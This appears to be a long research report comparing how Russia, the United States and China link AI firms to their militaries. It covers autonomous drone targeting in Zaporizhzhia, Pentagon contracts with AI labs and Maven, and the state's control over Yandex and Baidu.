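On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, a September opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) wrote that the drone had "determined targets on its own". Kontur wrote the following month that no fully autonomous drones were yet known.

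Dubow's article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* relies on a New York Times investigation (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian commanders and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone hit a wall before reaching the target, and it had not targeted the three people it killed.

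Investigators found no antennas on the drones they recovered in the city. The drone that killed the three had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals, according to a summary of the investigation by the independent Russian news site Meduza, in *NYT* (2026). These facts suggest that nobody was steering the drones, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. Stronger evidence that the drone selected its own target came from an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said it held terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

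Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. The photographs were of two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Only the hardware has outside confirmation, and the account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the strongest evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but CSIS's own study cautions that finding such components does not by itself confirm autonomy.

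Kramer and Kontur also seem to mean different things by "fully autonomous". Kramer uses the term for a drone that makes the final choice of target without a human. The Zaporizhzhia drone meets that standard if the Ukrainian account of its code is right. Kontur calls target recognition and terminal guidance "elements of autonomy", and appears to reserve "fully autonomous" for a drone that does more of the mission by itself. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and trained the software to look for a type of object, and the software chose the object. Dubow goes further than this evidence allows when he suggests that the drone's AI may have made all the targeting decisions.

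The disagreement about the V2U is harder to explain by differing definitions. Kontur lists it among the partly autonomous drones, while CSIS thinks it is likely fully autonomous and can search for and select its own targets. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other way to contact an operator. CSIS also cites a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator could have directed the May attack.

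The Zaporizhzhia drone was probably not the world's first AI drone to kill someone, despite the headline on Dubow's article. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer said its fully autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Bondar makes the narrower claim that Zaporizhzhia is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Humans still remotely pilot most of the drones the Russian military uses, according to *Russische militärische KI-Fähigkeiten* (Nadibaidze, 2026), a survey of Russian military AI.

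### "Sovereign" AI and foreign models

Putin presents domestic AI as a matter of culture and security. At a Sber conference in 2023 he said that Western language models "simply ignore and cancel Russian culture", as the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2025) reported. In November 2025 he said that public administration, the security services and defence must use only domestic AI. He also called for a national headquarters, above the ministries, to coordinate the use of AI.

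In July 2026 Putin signed a law that defines two favoured kinds of AI model. "Sovereign" models may contain only Russian components, while "national" models may include open foreign ones, according to Goncharuk's article in the government newspaper, *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Both must conform to "traditional spiritual and moral values". In return, their developers can get state data for training, according to *普京签署俄罗斯人工智能管理法* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes the law as putting domestic models under state control.

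The law officially covers only civilian AI. Nadibaidze explains that military uses fall under the Defence Ministry's guidelines and the State Armament Programme, a classified ten-year plan, but that civilian advances still reach the armed forces. A company could therefore train a model on state data under the civilian law, and the army could later adapt it under rules that outsiders cannot read.

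The armed forces also use foreign models. CSIS found that Russian developers adapt open-weight models for government and military use, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. As in China, they can do this without help from the companies that made the models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the Russian military's use of AI for text analysis and higher-level decision support as secondary and experimental. These models therefore probably matter less at the front than the vision software in drones.

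Civilian companies are making a similar choice. They are turning to Chinese models because these are cheaper and can run on domestic infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes this as a new form of Russia's old dependence on foreign technology. The dependence is fairly mild because developers cannot take back open-weight models once they are released, but Russia would still need foreign companies to keep publishing better ones.

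### Chips, specialists and electricity

Dependence on foreign chips is harder to escape. Russia cannot make the most advanced chips because it has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Even some computers that Russia presents as its own contain smuggled AI chips. Sokolov gives the Delta Sprut XL as an example in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

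CSIS searched Ukrainian military intelligence's database of components from captured or destroyed Russian weapons and identified 705 drone components that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 69% of the memory units, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. CSIS included every processor theoretically capable of running AI, so the figures do not show how many of these drones used it.

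China serves Russia more as a transit route for components than as their manufacturer. Kontur reports that 69% of 174 components in three types of drone were of American origin, while 67% of supplies went through China. Other goods arrive through India, which shipped more than $416 million worth of computer equipment and servers to Russia in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Companies Obtain $108 Million in Nvidia Products Despite Western Sanctions* reports that investigators have traced more than $108 million in Nvidia products to Russian companies since the 2022 invasion. The outlet is backed by the Ukrainian state, which wants tighter export controls.

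Physical evidence supports the claim that the trade continues. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile with markings that dated it to March 2025, three years after the invasion and the export restrictions that followed. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track every resale.

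Kontur estimates that sanctions have roughly doubled the price of restricted microelectronics. The extra cost is trivial for an expensive missile but matters more for a basic Molniya drone, because a Jetson costs about as much as the whole drone originally did. This may be one reason the mass-produced versions have simpler guidance.

Large language models are much harder to supply because training them takes data centres with many powerful chips and plenty of electricity. Russia plans to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. Its AI industry was already short of chips and electricity before Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres in October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

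Specialists are scarce too. Dubow argues that the annexation of Crimea in 2014 cut Russian academics off from colleagues abroad just as modern AI was starting to advance quickly, and that the 2022 invasion drove technical workers out of the country. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. New graduates will not quickly replace experienced researchers, but many could adapt an existing vision model for a drone.

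## How does the United States tie AI firms to its military?

The United States ties AI firms to its armed forces mainly through contracts, and the government has mostly bought from these firms rather than owned them. US surveillance laws can compel communications companies to hand over data, but no US law imposes a duty as broad as the one in Article 7 of China's intelligence law. The contracts now cover more than software. Under agreements signed in 2025 and 2026, AI companies advise the Pentagon on strategy, and OpenAI has agreed to send engineers to military commands. The Army has also made several technology executives reserve officers.

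### From cloud contracts to AI laboratories

Pentagon research money helped build Silicon Valley. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) trace Google's method of ranking web pages and Apple's assistant Siri partly to Pentagon-funded research. They write for the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute that wants stricter rules for military AI.

In 2018, as Toh and Ayoub recount, the Pentagon admitted that its separate, poorly connected computer systems could not keep up with its use of data and AI, and announced plans to rent computing power from cloud companies. US intelligence agencies contracted Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle in 2020, in a deal reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. In 2022 the Pentagon hired the same companies, except IBM, for up to $9 billion. These contracts later mattered for AI because a model can work on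 secret data only if someone runs computers approved to hold it.

Other entrepreneurs founded companies to sell to the security services. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp started Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001, hoping that the methods PayPal used to spot fraud could also spot terrorists. Palmer Luckey and several partners founded Anduril in 2017. Its early work included surveillance towers on the Mexican border, and it now supplies the military with drones that run on the same software.

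Palantir's annual defence revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, took in $76 billion in 2025, so neither company is close to displacing the traditional arms makers. But Palantir also earns money when some of its competitors win contracts, because start-ups such as Saildrone and Shield AI rely on it for key components of their products.

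The AI laboratories were the last to form ties with the military. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to put Claude models on classified networks. Google, which had left the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests, dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. OpenAI now argues that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adding AI to their systems.

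### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the first payments could be far smaller. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the award. The agreements are "other transactions", which fall outside the standard purchasing rules, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*.

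The choice of xAI surprised some observers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that President Trump had recently threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts and that xAI's chatbot Grok had just produced a series of antisemitic comments. DefenseScoop, a defence technology outlet, asked how the Pentagon had checked that the four companies' models were safe for military use, but did not get a full answer.

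Little more was public until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept is critical of the military and is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, but the article quotes the contracts directly.

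The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses include warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The CDAO wanted "agentic" tools, in which a model carries out a series of steps. Such a tool might read classified reports, compare them and recommend what to do. The Pentagon later added more products to the order but redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

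The documents are more specific about what the companies' staff must do:

- Brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google must also give briefings on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries".
- Send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.
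- Forecast the risks that the next generation of models might bring.
- Under a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract, place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. The company can send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region.

In return, the companies can receive sensitive information, including test data for military uses and briefings on operational missions and threats.

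Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects most strongly to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and that their forecasts so far have had little evidence to support them. The Pentagon argues that the companies know best what is coming next. Both arguments can be right, and the Pentagon could ask for the companies' forecasts and pay someone independent to check them.

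### "Minimal refusal rates"

Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. Soldiers may have good reasons to ask about weapons, so a model with civilian settings could refuse legitimate military work. One of the OpenAI documents, an updated contract labelled P00003, includes a request for a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that refuses the Pentagon as rarely as possible. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a heavily redacted page with the clause. The page does not make clear whether the Pentagon wanted fewer mistaken refusals or wanted the model to do things that OpenAI forbids.

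OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the company accepted the clause. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final contract does not contain it. There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. Both sides also signed a paper on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the signed version was the one with the clause, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation.

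The signature doesn't prove that the released text is the one the two sides signed, because they could have signed a different text with the same label. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But even according to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

### The terms that OpenAI has published

OpenAI published part of its contract to provide models on the Pentagon's classified networks in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the day after reaching the deal. The company describes three red lines: its models may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon may otherwise use the models for "all lawful purposes".

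OpenAI's contract language is weaker than the red lines. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July 2026 letter to the defense secretary (Warren, 2026). The main rule is a directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract supports this for the weapons directive, which it cites by date, but it cites the surveillance laws only by title.

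OpenAI relies more on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. The company keeps its own safety filters running, and staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow.

This is an obstacle to one kind of weapon, but a language model can also contribute at an earlier stage. Toh and Ayoub describe a successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, in a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms. The company plans to use an OpenAI model to translate a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. The commander would still give the orders, but the model would help direct weapons.

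After a public backlash, OpenAI said on 2 March that it and the Pentagon had added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans to their agreement, including surveillance through personal data bought from commercial brokers. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its models. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it on 3 March.

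### How a model reaches an operator

A commercial AI model usually passes through several companies before a soldier uses it. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, is a typical example.

1. A laboratory trains the model and agrees terms of use with the Pentagon.
2. A cloud company installs it on computers approved for secret data. Google can do this itself, because it has a version of its cloud that is cut off from the internet and cleared for classified work.
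3. Palantir connects the model to military data through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, a layer of software that passes questions to the model and returns the answers.
4. An analyst or commander types a question, or works from a map on which AI has already marked possible targets.

Language models are only one part of Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The system gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Separate computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The operator can select a target, use distance, time and fuel to compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. The language models answer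 questions about this material, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, but the exercise result does not measure accuracy. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators may become too willing to accept the software's recommendations.

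The Pentagon has made a long-term commitment to Palantir's Maven system. It gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and, a year later, raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding in the defence budget, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. Every combatant command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, but it extrapolated that number from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

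The Pentagon has found Anthropic easier to replace than Palantir. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks and powered Maven's language tools until the Pentagon fell out with the company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters all of its Maven work had moved to other models by September 2026. Michael said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, but the switch did happen within months. Palantir stayed throughout and would be much harder to remove because its software connects the data, the models and the users.

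The chain also makes it hard for a laboratory to know how its model is being used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI says its filters let it check that the Pentagon respects its red lines. There is no public information on whether those filters work when an operator reaches ChatGPT through Palantir's software. The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment to OpenAI's contract might explain this, but the government redacted all of it.

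### Reserve officers, officials and lobbyists

The Army has a reserve unit for technology executives called Detachment 201. Its first four members joined as lieutenant colonels in June 2025. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. A year later the Army added three more, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, according to The Next Web.

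The executives in the Army's Executive Innovation Corps serve part-time as senior advisers. Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually* (2025) reported that the Army had not said which projects they would work on when it set up the unit. The Army says that the executives take no part in its contracts with companies, but the first four did not recuse themselves from their employers' business with the Pentagon. Toh and Ayoub think their advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology. This seems plausible, since an adviser who helps decide how a unit should use AI also affects what it will want to buy.

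Other people from the industry have taken civilian posts. Michael Obadal, who left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, said he would give up his remaining shares in the company and stay out of most decisions that affect its finances. The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Marc Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, advised the Trump administration on candidates for defence and intelligence jobs.

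This kind of influence began before the second Trump administration. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018. In 2021, Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law with support from both parties.

The newer defence companies also lobby heavily for their size. From 2020 to 2025, annual lobbying spending roughly doubled at Palantir, to $4.4 million, and roughly tripled at Anduril, to $1.7 million. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million in 2025. Relative to defence revenue, Palantir spent about thirty times as much as Lockheed, though it also has civilian business to lobby for. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be copying the traditional arms makers, which spread their factories across many congressional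 districts to win political support.

### Shareholdings and emergency powers

The US government has rarely owned shares in AI companies. One exception is Palantir, which received early money from In-Q-Tel, a venture fund the CIA helped set up in 1999.

In 2025 the Trump administration started taking much larger stakes in companies that AI and weapons makers depend on. In July the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which produces rare earths used in magnets for drones and missiles, and became its largest shareholder. In August the government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel, paying largely with subsidies it had already promised the company. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has much less formal power than a golden share would give it.

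More investments may follow. The Pentagon has hired a headhunting firm to recruit bankers for a team that will handle $200 billion, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's summary of a New York Times report. It is unclear how much, if any, will go to AI companies.

The government's strongest formal power over companies comes from the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make companies fill defence orders before other customers' orders. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Act was designed for factories, and how far it applies to AI is uncertain. A president could plausibly use it to get computing time or access to a model already on sale, but it is much less clear whether a president could make a company retrain a model or drop its usage limits. In 2023 President Biden used the Act only to get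 information, ordering developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. Trump later revoked that order.

### Ordinary procurement or an American form of fusion?

Much of this is normal for the defence industry. Arms makers have long sent technicians to military bases, briefed officers on new technology and hired former officials. On this view, AI companies are independent suppliers that compete for work, negotiate terms and can leave. Google left Project Maven, and OpenAI says it removed a clause it disliked. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and challenged the resulting punishment in court. In August 2026, a federal judge overturned one of the Pentagon's two rulings against the company.

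Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thinks the relationship is closer than that. She told The Intercept that the laboratories' engineers are working "in lockstep" with the military to build surveillance and targeting systems, and that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. Two features of the 2025 agreements support her view. The companies are contracted to advise on the strategy that determines what the Pentagon will buy from them. The Pentagon also briefs them on missions and threats, partly "to inform development / release of technologies". Military needs could therefore affect models that civilians also use, which doesn't happen with missile orders.

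The US military's adoption of AI is well ahead of anything outsiders have documented in China, since American commanders use frontier models in combat through Maven. In this respect, the United States may already have more of what China wants from military-civil fusion than China does. But the US government has less control over its AI firms than China's does. American firms have no party branches and can fight the government in open court, and much of the influence runs from the firms to the state.

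The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the main evidence that government control over AI firms is growing. The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and bought from other companies, as an ordinary customer would, but it also declared Anthropic a security risk. Warren cites reports that officials hoped their May 2026 deals with eight other companies would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. For now, "procurement" describes the legal relationship better than "fusion" does, but it understates how closely the Pentagon and AI firms work together.

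The full contracts would show how much the companies have conceded. Warren asked the Pentagon for the terms of all eight deals and whether they were the same for each company. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of the companies other than OpenAI. The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had deleted public entries for roughly $200 million in older contracts related to Project Maven and cited national security exemptions when he asked why.

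## What do Baidu, Yandex and Google show about search firms and the state?

Yandex, Baidu and Google all started as search engines between 1997 and 2000, which makes them easier to compare than whole national industries. All three now develop AI in countries whose armed forces want more of it. The Kremlin gained a say over who could own Yandex, and eventually over who bought it. The US government has no such power over Google, yet Google supplies AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Baidu opened a laboratory with a Chinese military research institute in 2018, but most of the other evidence of its military ties is weaker than the company's critics suggest.

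### Why states take an interest in search

A search engine's rankings affect what people read. Yandex used to show five news stories on its home page, one of the most visited pages on the Russian internet, according to *How the Kremlin Subjugated Yandex* (Marin, 2023). After Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, the Kremlin disliked how the news had looked online. The senior official Vladislav Surkov came to Yandex's headquarters with a list of questions about how its news service worked, according to *Yandex*, a history by Mironenko, a co-founder of the independent Russian news outlet The Bell.

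Search companies also hold records of what people searched for, where they went and whom they wrote to. Their maps can help the police. Baidu Maps is part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system for monitoring Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to a letter from the chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Senate Committee on Aging (2025).

Search firms need large data centres to answer so many queries, and they can also use them to rent out computing power as a cloud service. Google and Yandex both built cloud businesses. When Baidu opened its laboratory with the military institute, the vice president in charge of its cloud division represented the company.

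Ranking pages and choosing advertisements are prediction problems, so search companies had commercial reasons to hire machine-learning researchers early. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind now builds Google's Gemini models. In 2017 China's economic planning agency chose Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, as Synced's *Institution of Deep Learning* reported.

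Political officials and the police have the most use for a search company's news rankings, e-mails and location records, while armed forces have more use for its maps, computing power and AI models.

### Yandex sells a golden share

In its early years, Yandex looked for investors who would leave its founder, Arkady Volozh, in charge. In 2000 he chose Baring Vostok, the fund of the foreign investor Michael Calvey, which acquired 35.7% of the company. Google's founders offered to buy Yandex at the end of 2003, but Yandex declined.

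By early 2008 Yandex was preparing to sell shares in the United States. Russian officials privately told its founders that the company was strategically important but had the wrong shareholders, meaning Western ones. That summer Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, tried to buy a large stake, but existing shareholders rejected his bid. Volozh then brought in Alexander Voloshin, who had once run President Boris Yeltsin's administration, to negotiate with the Kremlin.

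The two sides reached a compromise in spring 2009. Yandex sold a golden share to the state-owned bank Sberbank for one euro. The share let the bank veto any deal that would give a single shareholder more than 25% of the company. Yandex went ahead with its American share sale in 2011.

It is unclear how willingly Yandex agreed. Mironenko describes the golden share as protection from the company's political problems, while the Jamestown Foundation's *The Yandex Affair* (2019) describes a forced sale. Both may be fair, since Yandex got its share sale but probably had to give the state something in return. The veto covered only who could own Yandex and gave Sberbank no power to tell the company what to build.

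The state had also protected Yandex from a competitor. Google was gaining users in Russia and had signed an agreement to buy Begun, an advertising service owned by Yandex's rival Rambler. The agreement would also have switched Rambler's home page to Google's search engine. Yandex campaigned against the purchase, and Russia's antitrust regulator rejected it. Marin thinks the deal would have put Google at the top of the Russian market for this kind of advertising.

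### The Public Interest Foundation

The compromise lasted about ten years. In October 2018 Sberbank, which was trying to become Russia's leading technology company, offered to buy up to 30% of Yandex. Two people told The Bell that the bank presented its offer as protection against influential figures who wanted the company for themselves. In July 2019 a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, introduced a bill to limit foreign ownership of Russian internet companies to 20% of voting shares. Yandex's parent company was Dutch, and about 85% of its shares traded on Nasdaq in New York.

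Yandex responded in November 2019 with a proposal for a new body, the Public Interest Foundation. A board of 11 Russian citizens would run it, and it would take over the golden share from Sberbank, according to the news report *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*. The foundation would have more power than the bank had:

- It could block anyone from acquiring more than 10% of the votes. Sberbank's threshold had been 25%.
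- It could nominate two members of Yandex's board.
- It could veto decisions that affected national security. The Bell's *Yandex*, a shorter account of the same history, adds that the veto covered deals involving Russian users' personal data.

Gorelkin withdrew his bill on the day Yandex announced the plan. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that the government had taken part in the decision. But Volozh told the news agency Interfax that Yandex had discussed the plan with the Kremlin and received "broad support", which makes the denial hard to believe.

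Some reports called this nationalisation, but the Jamestown Foundation argued at the time that the state had mainly secured the right to stop a sale to a real foreign investor. The authorities could already censor Yandex's search results and read its users' e-mails. After Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, Yandex's search engine began to omit news about protests, and the company blocked online wallets that activists used to raise money. Opposition activists' e-mails often reached the police and security services.

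The Jamestown Foundation also suspected a financial motive. Yandex lost about a quarter of its market value in the ten weeks before the settlement and regained all of it within days. Anyone who knew of the settlement in advance could have profited greatly, but the foundation's article does not identify anyone who did.

The new veto on national security grounds was broader than the old one, because much of what a search company does with data could count as a national security matter. But a veto can only block decisions, so the state would still have needed an order, a contract or cooperative managers to get military work from Yandex.

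### Yandex News and the war

Yandex News used an algorithm to choose top stories from many publications, and its managers argued that this made censorship impossible. But the state limited which publications the algorithm could choose from. A law passed at the end of 2016 made news aggregators responsible for false information from unlicensed publications, so Yandex stopped including them. Leaked source code and an investigation by the news site Meduza later confirmed that Yandex also kept an approved list of outlets whose stories could appear on the main page.

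Immediately after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Yandex decided to sell its news service and yandex.ru home page to VK, another Russian internet company. The pressure on Yandex continued, and links to Instagram, Facebook and independent news sites such as Meduza disappeared from its search results. Yandex Maps also stopped showing borders between countries.

Many employees left Russia, and Yandex opened an office for 2,000 people in Serbia. In September 2022 the company published the source code of YDB, its system for storing and processing large amounts of data. According to Marin, many experts believed its managers were really moving the technology abroad.

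The risk of losing more engineers also limited what the government could do. Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, suggested putting Yandex under external management, which would have amounted to nationalising it. The idea got little support, which Marin attributes to fears that it would disrupt the company and worsen Russia's shortage of technical specialists.

Volozh, who had stayed in Israel after the invasion, had given up his posts at Yandex by the end of 2022. In August 2023 he called the war a "barbaric invasion" and said his history with the company was over. Putin replied that Volozh was trying to preserve his business, and wished him a good life in Israel. By October, reports suggested that Volozh would receive about $70–80 million for his stake instead of $250 million. Marin thinks speaking out may have cost Volozh the difference, but also suggests that he may have spoken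 out because he no longer expected to get anything.

### The 2024 sale

In 2024 Yandex announced terms for selling its Russian businesses, which brought in about 95% of its revenue, for $5.2 billion. A fund for up to 50 of the company's Russian executives would get 35%. The venture investor Alexander Chachava would get 25%, the financier Pavel Prass and a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil 15% each, and the former Gazprom manager Alexander Ryazanov 10%.

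Mironenko reports that the Kremlin official Sergey Kiriyenko oversaw the search for buyers. Earlier candidates had included some of Russia's richest men, but all of them had been placed under Western sanctions by the time of the deal. Of the outside buyers, only Lukoil had ever made a comparable purchase. Mironenko expects Prass to represent the interests of Yury Kovalchuk, a friend of Putin who is under sanctions, an inference based on Prass's work with companies that Kovalchuk controls. The buyers declined to answer The Bell's questions.

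After one year, the ownership could also change without the public finding out. The buyers agreed to keep their stakes only for that year, and they bought through a closed mutual fund, which Russian law does not require to name its beneficial owners.

The Dutch parent company kept several young businesses abroad, including the cloud company Nebius and the driverless-car developer Avride. Negotiators at first expected the parent to receive a broad licence to develop Yandex's cloud and driverless-car technology. After Volozh's anti-war statement, they discussed only temporary licences, and two people close to the talks told The Bell that engineers would have to rewrite the code once these expired. The state's approval therefore affected what happened to the technology as well as who owned the company, though Russia still lost some of the people who had built it.

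### Does the Russian army use Yandex?

None of this shows that Yandex works for the Russian armed forces. Marin and Mironenko describe pressure over ownership, news and personal data, but neither describes a military contract. Police access to an activist's e-mails is a tie to the security state, but it does not help the army.

Yandex has some contact with the military leadership through Putin's AI commission, where its representatives sit alongside the defence minister. Officials could easily use the commission to ask for help, but membership doesn't show that anyone has asked or that Yandex has agreed. An army could use Yandex's maps, data centres and driverless-car software. Ukraine attacked the data centres in October 2026, but the strikes don't show what the centres were being used for.

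This is thin evidence that the army uses Yandex's technology, although the state's control over the company is well established. Military use still can't be ruled out, because Russia's main armament programme is classified and a company under this much pressure would be unlikely to advertise its military customers.

### Baidu's laboratory with a military institute

The best evidence that Baidu has worked with the Chinese military comes from a 2018 ceremony in Nanjing. Yin Shiming, then Baidu's vice president for cloud computing, unveiled a plaque with Mao Yongqing, the head of a research institute at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to OZY's *China's 'Civil-Military Fusion' Has Washington Worried* (2018), the plaque announced a "joint lab for intelligent command and control technology". Commanders use command and control systems to direct military operations.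 Mao's institute develops electronic warfare technology for the PLA, and CETC, a state conglomerate, later won 90 of the AI contracts in the study by McFaul and colleagues.

Mao called the laboratory an example of military-civil fusion, and Yin said that the partners should combine their computing, data and logic resources to advance the use of AI "in the area of defense". The PLA's use of DeepSeek's published models requires nothing from the developer, whereas in this case a senior Baidu executive publicly agreed to military work.

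No product of the laboratory has become public, and the ceremony does not show how much money or how many engineers Baidu committed. Xi had made military-civil fusion a national strategy three years earlier, so a technology company had good political reasons to sign such an agreement even if it expected little to come of it. The laboratory may also have done classified work. The ceremony is good evidence that Baidu was willing to help the military in 2018, but very weak evidence of what the PLA received.

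### The Ernie Bot paper

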